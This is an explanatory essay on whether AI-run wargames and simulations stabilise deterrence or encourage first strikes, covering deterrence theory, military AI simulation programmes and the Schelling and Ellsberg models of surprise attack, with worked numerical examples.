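# AI-run wargaming and simulation: does it stabilise deterrence between states or make first strikes more tempting?

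## What are deterrence, a first strike and an AI-run wargame?

AI-run wargaming is the use of artificial intelligence to play out a hypothetical conflict. Language models, which are AI systems that read and write text, play presidents and generals or decide the outcomes of their orders. Other programs simulate the same battle thousands of times to search for a winning plan. The practice descends from the Kriegsspiel, a map game that a Prussian officer named von Reiswitz and his son developed in the 1820s. Armed forces have used such games ever since to train staff and test plans. AI makes the games faster and cheaper, and its results look like a forecast. Wargaming can affect deterrence because a government that trusts the forecast may use it to judge whether a war is worth starting.

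### Deterrence and the first strike

Deterrence means keeping a rival from attacking by making it expect that the attack will fail or that it will lose more than it gains. In deterrence by denial, the rival expects to fail. For example, a coastal state might hide anti-ship missiles behind its beaches so that an invasion fleet has little chance of landing. The political scientist John Mearsheimer, quoted by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes denial as "convincing an opponent that he will not attain his goals on the battlefield". A state that cannot stop the landing can use deterrence by punishment instead, threatening to destroy the invader's ports and cities in return.

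In the formal model in *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (Nakao, 2019), denial raises the chance of stopping an attack, and punishment raises the attacker's losses. To use invented numbers, suppose a government values a disputed island at 100, gives an invasion a 60 per cent chance of success, and expects losses equivalent to 40 whether it wins or not. Attacking is then worth 60 − 40 = 20 more than leaving the island alone. If hidden missiles cut the chance of success to 30 per cent, the value of attacking falls to 30 − 40 = −10, and denial deters the invasion. A believable threat of punishment that raises the expected losses to 70 also lowers the value to 60 − 70 = −10, without changing the chance of success.

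All of these quantities are the attacker's estimates, so missiles it does not know about do not deter it, however many ships they would sink. *Beyond deterrence* (2023), an article on denial, similarly argues that the power to deny matters before a war as well as during one, because it influences a potential attacker's calculations.

A first strike is an attack that opens a war and aims to destroy the rival's ability to fight back, for example by hitting its bombers with missiles before they can take off. Strategists use the term "counterforce" for attacks on weapons and command systems rather than cities. A second strike is retaliation with whatever forces survive. A state has a second-strike capability if those forces could still do unacceptable damage. The standard example is nuclear-armed submarines hidden at sea.

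Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. Two states have it if they keep their missiles on hidden submarines, but not if they park their bombers in the open within each other's reach, because then whoever strikes first keeps an air force and the other loses its own. Arms-race stability is the condition in which, between crises, neither side has much to gain from building more or different weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union sought it in 1972 when they agreed to limit missile defences, so that neither would need extra missiles to overwhelm the other's shield. A step that strengthens one kind of stability can weaken the other. For example, a state that buries its missiles deeper makes a first strike against them harder, but may also prompt its rival to build more accurate missiles.

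A state makes a pre-emptive attack because it believes its rival is about to attack. Israel gave this reason for its strike on Egypt's airfields in June 1967, though historians still argue over how close an Egyptian attack was. A state makes a preventive attack because it expects its rival to be stronger later, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, before Iraq had a nuclear weapon. A pre-emptive attacker thinks it has hours or days to act, while a preventive attacker may have years. Neither kind of attack has to be a first strike in the full sense. The Osirak raid, for example, did not target Iraq's army or air force.

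### Wargames and simulations

A wargame is a mock conflict in which players' decisions change what happens next. A simulation is a computer model of a conflict that runs from inputs to outcomes, often many times with random variation. An analyst modelling the invasion of an island might enter the number of ships on each side, the accuracy of their missiles and the range of likely weather, run the model a thousand times, and find that the island falls in 300 runs. People choose the inputs but make no decisions during a run, so the outcome can't change because a player loses their nerve.

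Wargames and simulations are often used together. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) treats simulation as one element of a wargame, which may be used to determine outcomes, and warns against mistaking it for the wargame itself. Deciding what results from the players' moves is called adjudication. In free adjudication, experienced umpires use their judgement. In rigid adjudication, fixed rules and data determine the results, sometimes inside a computer with no umpire. In semi-rigid adjudication, the umpire starts from the rules but can overrule them.

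The UK Ministry of Defence says that nobody can reproduce a wargame exactly, because different players make different choices from the same starting position, and that a wargame can show that an outcome is plausible but not that it is probable. A simulation does produce a probability, but only of an event inside the model. Whether that probability applies to the real world depends on validation, which means testing the model's outputs against the real events it is meant to represent.

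A game in which AI makes all the decisions is hard to classify as either a wargame or a simulation. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook*, which is not official NATO doctrine, requires human players in a wargame and uses the term computer- or simulation-assisted analysis when an automated system decides. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, concede that "simulated wargame" would be the correct name for a fully automated game, but then mostly drop the distinction, as common usage does. The distinction still matters because an all-AI game looks like a wargame, with leaders who reason and bargain, but can be repeated like a simulation. Its operators can run it a thousand times and report a percentage, which a reader could easily mistake for a forecast of what human leaders would do.

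### Player, adjudicator, searcher

AI can fill three roles in a wargame or simulation. As a player, it makes decisions for a leader, a staff or a state. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from George Mason University's National Security Institute (NSI), describes an exercise in which an off-the-shelf AI system played Russia against humans representing NATO members. A weighted model of Russian priorities, institutions and limits on escalation guided the system's decisions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play both leaders in a nuclear crisis.

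In Snow Globe, the open-source system that Hogan and Brennen built, each AI player receives the record of the game so far, a written description of its character, and a request for the action or actions it will take in response. It answers in ordinary prose, with no menu of permitted moves.

An AI adjudicator decides what the players' moves lead to. Some seminars at the US Army War College used language models to speed up this work in the 2026 academic year, according to War Room (2026), the college's online journal. Snow Globe's adjudicator takes the players' plans and writes a single account of the period the turn covers, such as a month. Its instructions also call for unexpected consequences, because riots and accidents happen in real crises without any leader ordering them. Hogan and Brennen remark that inventing these events puts hallucination, usually criticised as a fault in language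 models, to good use. Planners should be careful with the results, because such an adjudicator produces a believable story without calculating ranges or losses, unless someone connects it to a combat model.

As a searcher, AI generates many candidate plans, tries them in a simulation, keeps those that score well and develops them further. *SCEPTER*, a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, explores courses of action at machine speed in simplified models. Detailed simulators and human reviewers then check the few that perform best. The system in *IFPV* (2026) generates operational plans, tests them against a simulated opponent that reacts as the fighting goes on, and feeds the measured results back into planning.

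The jobs call for different kinds of AI. In *Shall We Play a Game?*, a review of 100 studies, Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) point out that search and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) suit games with fixed rules and a limited set of moves, such as chess. Language models make it possible to run games in which players may propose anything they can put into words. A crisis between states has elements of both, including numbers such as a missile's range and language such as an ultimatum.

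### One turn of an island crisis

A wargame might involve two invented states, Arden and Brask. Brask holds Tern Island, which lies off Arden's coast and which Arden claims. Arden has begun a naval exercise nearby. Brask keeps most of its fighter aircraft at a single mainland base. Each turn covers a week.

With human players, two teams of officers and diplomats sit in separate rooms and the umpires sit in a third. Each team reads a briefing limited to what its own intelligence service would know. Arden's players argue for an hour. The admiral wants a blockade; the foreign minister worries about Brask's allies and gets a private message added to the order. Brask's players, unaware of these orders, send a supply convoy with two frigates and spread their fighters over four smaller airfields. The umpires read both sets of orders. Their rules give a one-in-six chance of shooting when a convoy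 meets a blockade, so they roll a die, get a four, and rule that the convoy turns back. Each team then hears only what it could have observed. Arden's players learn that the fighters have left their base and cannot agree whether Brask is protecting them or preparing to use them. The umpires write down this argument so they can ask about it afterwards.

In an AI-run version, language models do all three jobs. One receives a description of Arden's president, the events so far and a request for orders, and another receives the same for Brask. Both return orders within seconds. A third model then writes up the week's events, in which the convoy turns back and a fishing boat sinks in the confusion. The models' output varies at random from run to run, so the operators can replay the week 500 times and count the runs that end in shooting.

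Meanwhile, Arden's planners run a searcher in a simulation of the two forces. It tries 5,000 plans and runs each one 200 times. The best blockade plan takes the island in 30 per cent of runs. The top-ranked plan takes it in 60 per cent, and it opens with missiles on Brask's fighter base in the first hour, before the aircraft can disperse. Nobody in the human game had proposed a first strike. The searcher's top plan includes one because an analyst had entered twelve hours as the time Brask needs to disperse its fighters, and much of the plan's score depends on that figure.

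### Three routes from simulation to deterrence

Simulation can change what a state believes about a war. Arden's government had estimated its chance of winning at 30 per cent, but now has a simulation report with an estimate of 60 per cent. Using the earlier values of 100 for the prize and 40 for the losses from fighting, the new estimate raises the expected value of attacking from −10 to +20, even though no forces have moved. Simulation can also make a state more cautious. In 1905 Major General J. M. Grierson ran a five-month British wargame of a war between Germany and France, in which carrying the army across the Channel took 34 days instead of the seven the Admiralty had expected.

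Simulation can also change a state's plans. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, Grierson's game led Britain to rework its mobilisation and cross-Channel transport. Arden now has a new plan for destroying Brask's fighters, and if the twelve-hour figure is right, its real chance of success has risen along with its estimate. The same kind of search could also help Brask, because a defender that discovers how badly it fares with one airfield can build three more, which is deterrence by denial.

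The last way simulation can affect deterrence is through the rival's fears. Brask's government can become afraid without seeing Arden's results, just by knowing that Arden runs such searches and imagining what they find. Stephen Worman and Bryan Rooney, researchers at the US policy research organisation RAND, write in Defense One's *Should I use AI in my wargame?* (2025) that any dealing between two people involves at least four entities: the two people and each one's mental picture of the other. Once both states run simulations, each state's picture of the other must also include a guess at what the other's simulations have found. Out of fear, Brask might disperse its aircraft early, which would spoil Arden's plan. Arden might then mistake the dispersal for the start of an attack.

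### Two opposed hypotheses

The stabilising hypothesis is that simulation makes war less likely by reducing uncertainty. Governments that can foresee how a war would go would have less reason to gamble on one, and defenders could find their weak points before an attacker does. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes the central argument for military AI in general, which is that algorithms are likely to support deterrence so far as they reduce uncertainty. *Artificial Intelligence for Wargaming and Modeling* (Davis and Bracken, 2022) adds that AI should help players understand how an adversary sees a situation, even when the adversary is mistaken. A leader who understands that the other side is frightened may choose a less alarming move.

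Under the destabilising hypothesis, the same tools make a first strike more tempting. A precise percentage can give a government more confidence than its data justify. A search program rewarded for winning will find disarming attacks if the simulation contains any, and secrecy leaves the rival to assume the worst. Forecasts also go out of date, so a government that likes its odds today may not want to wait. CSIS lists related fears from the wider debate on military AI: planners who rely on brittle recommendations they cannot inspect, states that misjudge the balance of power, and "flash wars" that move too fast for human control. It also objects that the people who voice these fears had not tested them, and had relied on literature reviews and illustrative games.

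Whether AI-run wargames stabilise deterrence or make first strikes more tempting depends on more than their accuracy. An accurate forecast corrects a mistaken belief if both governments accept it, but it might reveal a real opening for attack if only one of them has it. The evidence therefore has to cover what each government learns and how it acts on that, as well as whether the models are right.

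The obvious way to test whether AI-run wargames are right is to compare their results with past wars. This isn't possible where the stakes are highest. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) observes that there have been no nuclear wars between states to study. A useful test of how the wargames affect plans would give attacker and defender the same AI system to search for plans, see whose prospects improve more, and then check whether the winning plans still work when the assumptions change.

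Evidence about fear has to come from people. CSIS built an experiment in which 29 players with at least ten years in national security faced an invented crisis between nuclear powers. It randomly assigned them to two groups whose briefings were identical except for the intelligence estimate's description of the rival's AI. Any difference between the groups' choices would suggest that this information had caused it.

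Games between AI models are much cheaper to run, but harder to interpret. Panda and Reddie argue that they yield data about language models and none about the human judgement that wargames are meant to reveal. That objection is strong if the question is how presidents behave, but weaker if governments start to take advice from the same models, because the models' habits would then affect the crisis. How far officials would defer to such advice is a separate question, and the best guide may be how they used the computer models they already had.

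## What AI simulations do armed forces run today?

The Pentagon began paying for an automated wargame in 1980, two years after its Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, criticised the way the United States analysed strategy. RAND wanted to combine the politics of human wargames, which nobody could repeat exactly, with the repeatable results of combat models, which left politics out. The project became the RAND Strategy Assessment System (RSAS). *The RAND Strategy Assessment Center* (Davis and Winnefeld, 1983) explains that the system replaced the human teams with decision models that followed rules of thumb, and linked them to a model of the forces in every theatre of a world war.

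Four programs, which RAND called agents, ran the war game. A Red Agent made decisions for the Soviet Union, a Blue Agent for the United States and a Scenario Agent for other countries. A Force Agent calculated the results of combat. Red and Blue each had a political level that chose a national strategy and a military level that carried it out from a branching war plan. Bennett and Davis (1984) write in *The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis* that users could automate all of the players or have people play some of the roles.

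In an invented example, Soviet armies enter West Germany and the Force Agent shows after five days that they have stalled. Under one of Red's rules, a stalled advance might lead Red to send reinforcements if NATO's nuclear warheads are still in storage, or to prepare a nuclear strike if NATO has moved them out. NATO has moved them, so Red prepares to strike, and Blue then responds according to its own rules. The analyst can now rerun the war with a more cautious Red leadership and everything else unchanged. If the war stays conventional, the leaders' attitude to risk made the difference, at least inside the model. A later version of RSAS came with two leadership models for each side so that analysts could make this kind of comparison.

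Paul Davis, who directed the work, thought people learned as much from writing the rules as from running them. *Some Lessons Learned from Building Red Agents* (Davis, 1989) describes applying the method to flexible response, NATO's policy of keeping open when it would turn from conventional to nuclear weapons. A programmer has to specify that point, which a minister can leave vague in a speech, along with how Soviet leaders would interpret the decision. Davis found that this rigour could change how people saw escalation and de-escalation, and that the outcome of a war in central Europe depended heavily on which strategy Red followed. Most combat simulations of the time set that strategy in a database of scripted moves, where few users would think to question it. The twelve hours that Arden's analyst allowed for dispersing Brask's fighters is a similar assumption.

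Davis thought the method could be revolutionary, but the Soviet Union, whose leaders Red represented, dissolved in 1991. RAND developed the combat side of RSAS into the Joint Integrated Contingency Model, a campaign simulation. The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat data, says that the Pentagon's combat models forecast the 1991 Gulf War rather poorly, and that Davis and his RAND colleague Donald Blumenthal described the field as resting on a "base of sand".

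One advantage of RSAS over today's AI players was that an analyst who doubted a decision by Red could find the rule responsible and change it. Language models contain no such list of rules. Operators can ask a model for its reasons, but these may not match what produced the decision.

### Ender's Foundry and Project Grant

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration renamed the Department of War in 2025, made AI simulation a priority in January 2026. In a strategy memorandum, the Department of War (2026) ordered seven "Pace-Setting Projects", including a simulation project called Ender's Foundry, and wanted a first demonstration of each within six months. Ender's Foundry seems to be named after *Ender's Game*, a 1985 novel whose hero destroys an alien species in what he thinks is a training exercise. The memorandum's only sentence on the project calls for faster "AI-enabled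 simulation capabilities" with "sim-dev and sim-ops feedback loops". Presumably, simulations would guide the development of weapons and tactics, and data from operations would be used to correct them.

Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave Congress a little more detail in May in his *Written Statement for the Record*. He described a simulation environment that would use data from live exercises to develop new tactics and improve how people and machines work together. The Pentagon is building it with DARPA, whose part of the work is called DISCORD. According to DARPA's *DISCORD* (2026), the programme "implements Ender's Foundry" with a tactics engine that combines live sensor readings and detailed simulation. It would give commanders a range of strategies instead of one optimal plan, partly so that an adversary can't predict which they will use.

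DISCORD was still at the proposal stage in the summer of 2026. DARPA set 9 July as the deadline for proposals. Ender's Foundry's first demonstration was due by the same date, six months after the strategy memorandum. The programme lasts 24 months, according to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA releases DISCORD solicitation*, so its final results are unlikely before the second half of 2028. Other parts of Ender's Foundry may be further along, but the Pentagon has not advertised any such progress. In September 2026 the website of Stanley's office, the CDAO, still described the project in the words of the January memorandum.

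Project Grant is more directly about deterrence, but vaguer. The memorandum says it will change deterrence "from static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". The Pentagon has not defined the phrase. A static posture might be a brigade that stays in the same barracks for ten years. Dynamic pressure could mean making a series of moves, such as sending bombers to a forward base or announcing an exercise, and observing how the rival responds to each. Stanley told Congress that the project helps break down barriers between military and intelligence data, and that US Indo-Pacific Command, which would direct a war with China, helps lead it. He listed no results, and the CDAO's website had none in September.

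If that reading is right, interpretable results will be hard to get. Suppose Arden sends a destroyer past Tern Island every week and Brask does not attack. Brask may have been deterred, or may never have planned an attack. If Brask instead disperses its fighters, Arden's analysts could count that as a success for the pressure, although the dispersal might be a step towards war. A simulation could estimate what Brask would have done without the destroyer, but the claim that pressure works would then depend on a model of Brask's leaders that nobody has validated.

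The strategy also gives the armed forces a financial reason to use AI in their wargames. Budget reviewers will examine any exercise or experiment that makes no meaningful use of AI or autonomous systems, and may adjust its resources. The Department of War also wants to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their release, which leaves little time to check how each one behaves as a player or an adjudicator.

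### Planning tools

Thunderforge is the best-known American attempt to plan whole campaigns with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, awarded the contract in March 2025. According to Breaking Defense (2025), the project is meant to reduce the hundreds of hours staff officers spend collecting data from incompatible computer systems before they can compare courses of action. That June, Indo-Pacific Command was about to use the tools in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which its headquarters fights a simulated enemy. An official quoted in Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) said it was the command's first use of online AI tools in such an exercise.

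The more ambitious part of Thunderforge was still only planned at the start of 2026. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), written for the main contractor, Scale AI, says that agents "will be designed to run thousands of physics-based simulations overnight" to test a plan's assumptions. Commanders would then have "living plans" that change with the battlefield, instead of binders that take two years to write. Tadross and Jonker call the result deterrence by decisional advantage, and compare it to a chess player who makes three moves for each of the opponent's. Scale AI is selling the product, and an opponent who expected to face this advantage would also have a reason to strike first.

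Indo-Pacific Command depended on one supplier, the AI company Anthropic, until the Trump administration banned the company's models across the government in early 2026, and the command then had to hurry to make its systems work with any model, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM was all in on Anthropic. Now it's working to adjust* (2026). Different models can behave differently in the same crisis, so a staff that changes supplier cannot assume that its earlier simulation results still hold.

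The US Army has a planning tool, COA-GPT, which generates and compares courses of action. Soldiers can draw their intentions on a shared map. The Army Research Laboratory took the tool to a large experiment at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. The laboratory's account, *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (DVIDS), says the tool could cut planning from hours or days to seconds, but gives no measure of the plans' quality.

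### Games for training and analysis

The clearest public example of an AI opponent is the Mindgame tournament, which Marine Corps University announced on 14 October 2026. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*, reports that service members, government civilians and contractors will play online from December until April 2027, commanding forces such as drone swarms and carrier strike groups. The game is Command Professional Edition, a military version of a commercial wargame. The AI opponent comes from Strategy Robot, a company founded by Tuomas Sandholm, the computer scientist whose programs beat professional poker players. The AI uses game theory to choose and revise its actions during play, whereas an ordinary computer opponent follows a script. A language model will discuss each game with the human player afterwards.

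Mindgame is for training, but it could also produce useful evidence about first strikes. Many people will face the same AI system under the same rules, so the organisers could count how often each side opens with an attack on the other's bases or carriers, and how often that wins. The results would still describe the game rather than real war, because a program can win by exploiting a mistake in how the game models missile defence, and human players risk no real lives.

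The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which works mainly for the US government, is developing GenWar more for analysis than for training. In 2025 it announced a laboratory for the work, with an opening planned for 2026. GenWar connects language models to AFSIM, a combat simulation that the US Air Force maintains. Users can set up a battle in ordinary English without waiting for specialists to program it, and AFSIM calculates who detects whom and which missiles hit. This addresses a weakness of systems such as Snow Globe, whose adjudicator writes believable accounts without calculating losses. It does not make AFSIM's assumptions more accurate, and users could forget those assumptions more easily when they can converse fluently with the simulation.

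Smaller projects are also appearing at lower levels of the armed forces. *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?*, a running series in Wargaming Weekly, reports that students at the US Naval War College built an AI tool for wargames, and that an Army air defence unit built one because its planning games were producing unrealistic casualty estimates. The series also reports that RAND researcher William Marcellino worries that AI is erasing the distinction between wargaming and simulation.

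NATO is interested in AI mostly for training. The same newsletter lists a report that the alliance wants more AI to streamline training and simulation, and Wargaming Weekly added one on AI in its Arctic wargaming in September 2026. Designing a large exercise is slow because someone has to invent a crisis and write its intelligence reports, news stories and diplomatic messages. Language models can draft all of these quickly. At this stage they affect deterrence indirectly, through the crises that officers rehearse. If a model regularly opened its scenarios with a surprise attack by the enemy, staff officers who trained on them would learn to expect one.

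### Chinese work on AI commanders

Chinese researchers have been building automated wargame players for about a decade. In 2017 CASIA-Prophet, a program from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, beat human teams seven games to one at a national wargaming competition.

In a 2024 paper from the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University, Jia Chenxing and colleagues went further, describing an AI commander that stands in for the most senior human commander in computer wargames involving all branches of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Senior commanders have little time for repeated simulations, and without them nobody in the game can make the top-level decisions. The team gave the AI commander the character of an experienced, calm strategist, which users can adjust, and limited its memory so that it forgets things as a person would. RAND's interchangeable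 Red leaderships had much the same purpose. The AI commander was a laboratory system, and the paper does not show that the PLA has let such a system make real decisions.

In 2025 researchers at Xi'an Technological University made the bolder claim that a system built on DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. That gives the humans about 17 seconds per scenario, which is too little time to plan a battle, so the assessments being compared must be very simple. Work like this shows what Chinese institutes are trying to build, but it is weaker evidence of what the PLA uses than a PLA exercise report or budget would be. American planners may still react to it.

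### Claude and the strikes on Iran

The reported use of AI simulation closest to a real opening attack was in the US and Israeli bombing of Iran, which began on 28 February 2026 (the US military called it Operation Epic Fury). US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's language model Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and "simulating battle scenarios", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude a few hours before the bombing began.

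Other outlets' accounts of the Journal's report differ on how Claude's use related to the strikes. Olson says Central Command used Claude during the strikes, while The Soufan Center (2026) says the simulations took place in the lead-up to them. In The Algemeiner's *Israel and US Used Anthropic's Claude and CIA Intelligence* (2026), the Journal's sources describe use by military headquarters around the world, including Central Command. That could mean that headquarters ran simulations routinely and that nobody simulated this particular attack.

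Claude was part of Central Command's Maven Smart System, according to Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026). Maven, made by the software company Palantir, combines intelligence, maps and targeting on one screen, and NATO bought a version in 2025. Defense One (2026) objects to accounts that treat Claude as the whole system rather than one component. The Washington Post reported that the combined system suggests targets, supports logistics and summarises intelligence, according to Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran*. Stanley credited Maven and a companion data system with helping US forces strike more than 13,000 targets, but he mentioned neither Claude nor simulation when he spoke to Congress about the war. Central Command declined to discuss specific systems, and Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment.

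"Simulating battle scenarios" could mean several things. An officer might have asked Claude how Iran would respond to losing its air defences and received a plausible story. Or staff might have used Claude to prepare the inputs for a combat simulation and summarise its numerical results. The Pentagon has not disclosed which of these happened, who read the results, whether they reached anyone before the decision to attack, or whether staff later compared the simulations with events. That comparison would be valuable because a good forecast might have included some of what Iran did. Stanley told Congress, for example, that Iranian drones and missiles attacked commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war.

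The report therefore cannot show that AI simulation made the first strike more tempting. According to The Algemeiner, the attackers adjusted the operation to catch senior Iranian officials at a Saturday morning meeting in Tehran. Intelligence about that meeting could explain the timing without any simulation. The case does show that by early 2026 a general-purpose language model was part of the system that a US command used to fight a war, and scenario simulation was among its reported uses.

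### The systems compared

Systems that are far from a decision to fight are generally the best documented. The Marine Corps advertises its tournament, and RAND published a description of how its automated leaders worked. For Iran, however, the claim about simulation comes from unnamed sources in one newspaper.

| System | Main use | Status | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSAS | Analysis | Built in the 1980s | Detailed reports by its builders |
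| Mindgame | Training | Play due from December 2026 | Official announcement, reported by Harper |
| NATO exercises and Arctic games | Training | Some use, extent unclear | Press reports listed by Wargaming Weekly |
| GenWar | Analysis | Laboratory planned for 2026 | Developer's description |
| China's AI commander | Analysis | Laboratory system in 2024 | Academic paper |
| CASIA-Prophet | Research on AI players | Won a contest in 2017 | Contest result |
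| Xi'an's DeepSeek system | Planning research | Claimed in 2025 | Researchers' own claim |
| Thunderforge | Planning | Due for exercise use in 2025 | Official's remarks and contractor's claims |
| COA-GPT | Planning | Field experiment in July 2026 | Army press release on DVIDS |
| Ender's Foundry, including DISCORD | Developing tactics; later, live decision support | DISCORD proposals closed in July 2026 | Official aims, no published results |
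| Project Grant | Planning deterrence, apparently | Under way | Official aim, no published results |
| Claude within Maven | Live decision support | Used in the 2026 Iran war | Use widely reported; simulation role rests on unnamed sources |

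## How does nuclear theory calculate the temptation to strike first?

Arden's search program can produce a plan for destroying Brask's fighters on the ground, but whether Arden's government uses the plan depends partly on what it expects Brask to do if Arden waits. American strategists studied this problem in the late 1950s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were building missiles that could reach each other's territory in about half an hour. They reduced the problem to a few estimates, and a simulation that changes any of them can make a first strike more or less tempting.

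### The burglar downstairs

The economist Thomas Schelling studied whether fear alone could push two rational opponents into a fight that neither wanted, first for RAND in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) and later in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). In the book, he imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may fire in self-defence because he thinks the householder is about to shoot, or because he thinks the householder expects him to shoot.

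In Schelling's model of the same standoff between two states, each state gets 1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for suffering one, and 0 if both attack at once. Each state also has a known chance of attacking when it shouldn't, perhaps through an accident or an irrational leader. If that chance is 20 per cent, waiting is worth (0.8 × 1) − (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.7 to the other state, while attacking is worth only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so both states wait. At 50 per cent, waiting and attacking are worth the same, and above that both states attack.

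In this model, the risk of war either stays at the level that accidents and irrationality create or jumps to certainty. If a 20 per cent risk is too small to justify an attack, both states can see that it is, so neither has to worry that the other will attack out of fear. Their fears therefore don't reinforce each other until a small risk of attack grows into a large one, as intuition suggests they would.

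If people shoot because they are nervous, each one's nervousness alarms the other, and fear escalates. Schelling found that fear can also escalate between calm governments with imperfect warning systems. An operator may miss a real bomber or mistake a seagull for one. A government that becomes more worried about a surprise attack will accept weaker evidence before it launches, which makes it more likely to launch on a false alarm. Its rival then has more to fear and lowers its own standard of evidence. Both would be safer with less sensitive systems, but an agreement would be hard to enforce, because inspectors can count radars more easily than they can check how long an officer will wait before acting on a warning.

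### The critical risk

In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960), then an economist at RAND, used the term "critical risk" for the chance of an enemy attack at which striking first becomes the better choice. In a simple version of his model, a state loses nothing if there is peace, F if it starts a war, and S if its rival attacks first. If the state puts the chance of a rival attack at q, its average loss from waiting is q × S, while its loss from striking first is F for certain. Striking first is therefore the better choice when q × S is greater than F, which means when q is above the critical risk of F/S.

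Suppose that Arden and Brask would each lose 60 by striking first (F) and 100 by being struck first (S), so that each has a threshold of 0.6. Arden thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Brask will attack. It waits, because its expected loss is 30 if it waits and 60 if it strikes. Then its planners find a way to destroy most of Brask's forces before they can hit back, which cuts Arden's F to 20 and its threshold to 0.2. Arden still puts the chance of an attack at 30 per cent, but striking first now carries the smaller expected loss, 20 compared with 30.

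If Brask learns of the plan, its own calculation changes in two ways. It has reason to raise its q, since Arden now has less to lose by attacking. It also has more to lose by waiting, because Arden's first strike would do more damage. If Brask's S rises from 100 to 150, its threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.4. A higher q and a lower threshold both make striking first more tempting for Brask.

Ellsberg's example was a proposal to put American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. They would be far more useful in an American first strike than in retaliation, because most would not survive a Soviet attack. Soviet leaders would have more to fear from waiting and more reason to expect an attack, so missiles intended to deter them could make them readier to strike. An analyst who asked only whether the missiles would increase the damage the Soviet Union would suffer if it attacked might still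 have approved the proposal, since a few could survive to retaliate. Ellsberg preferred measures such as missile submarines, which increase the damage an attacker would suffer without adding much to an American first strike. If F rises until it equals S, the threshold reaches 1, and even a government certain that an attack is coming gains nothing by striking first.

The simple formula can mislead when peace also brings losses. If Arden expects to lose 40 through a blockade or a political collapse even without a war, its original threshold of 0.6 falls to (60 − 40) / (100 − 40), or about 0.33. Ellsberg listed political losses of this kind among the things that could weaken deterrence. A forecast of decline can therefore make a first strike more tempting even if it contains nothing about weapons.

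The formula may also overstate the temptation, because it assumes that Arden's loss from striking first is the same whether or not the rival is attacking at that moment. A plan for destroying aircraft on a runway is worth much less if the aircraft have already taken off. Suppose Arden would lose 80 if both states attacked at once. Its original threshold would then be 0.75 instead of 0.6, and the new plan would reduce it to 0.5 instead of 0.2.

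The spiral that Schelling's open calculation ruled out can return when governments don't know what kind of rival they face. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, call this the Hobbesian trap. In an invented example, 10 per cent of governments would attack whatever happened. Another 15 per cent would attack if they thought the probability of the rival attacking was above 0.24, another 20 per cent if they thought it was above 0.6, and the remaining 55 per cent if they thought it was above 0.9. The determined attackers alone create a probability of only 0.1, so no other government attacks.

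Suppose that both states acquire plans that cut F by two-thirds, so the three thresholds fall to 0.08, 0.2 and 0.3. The original risk of 0.1 is now enough to make the next 15 per cent of governments attack, which raises the risk to 0.25. The next 20 per cent then attack, which raises it to 0.45, and everybody else follows, although nine in ten of these governments would have preferred peace. Baliga and Sjöström say that talks or costly signals of good intent can help, but that in general only a binding peace treaty prevents this outcome.

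Schelling argues that a state may gain by making its own surprise attack less likely to work, as long as its rival can see that it has done so. He compares the two sides to distrustful business partners who each put a padlock on their shared vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. By the same reasoning, Arden might make itself safer by helping Brask pay for concrete shelters for its fighters.

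### How many launchers survive?

For nuclear forces, much of the difference between F and S depends on how many weapons survive an attack. Analysts estimate this with exchange models, which calculate what each side has left after the other fires. *Stability* (1958), a top-secret American paper on inspecting missile forces, already used a mathematical model of surprise attack and retaliation.

In a basic exchange model, an attacker fires two warheads at each of 100 missile launchers. Each warhead has an independent 80 per cent chance of destroying its target. A launcher survives if both miss, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so about four of the 100 survive. If each warhead's chance of destroying its target rises to 90 per cent, the probability of survival falls to 0.01, and on average one launcher survives.

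Even if an attack has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, the chance of destroying all of them is only about 37 per cent (0.99 to the power of 100). On average one launcher survives, and in about 63 per cent of attacks at least one can still fire. The chance of complete success is much higher against a small force.

| Chance that one shot destroys its target | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that none of 100 survives | Chance that none of 10 survives |
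|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 2% | 66% |
| 90% | 1 | 37% | 90% |
| 95% | 0.25 | 78% | 98% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 99% | 99.9% |

Even a few surviving missiles matter because one nuclear missile can destroy a city. A conventional attack that destroyed 99 of 100 enemy aircraft would be a triumph, but if a nuclear attack missed one launcher in 100, the enemy could still destroy the attacker's capital.

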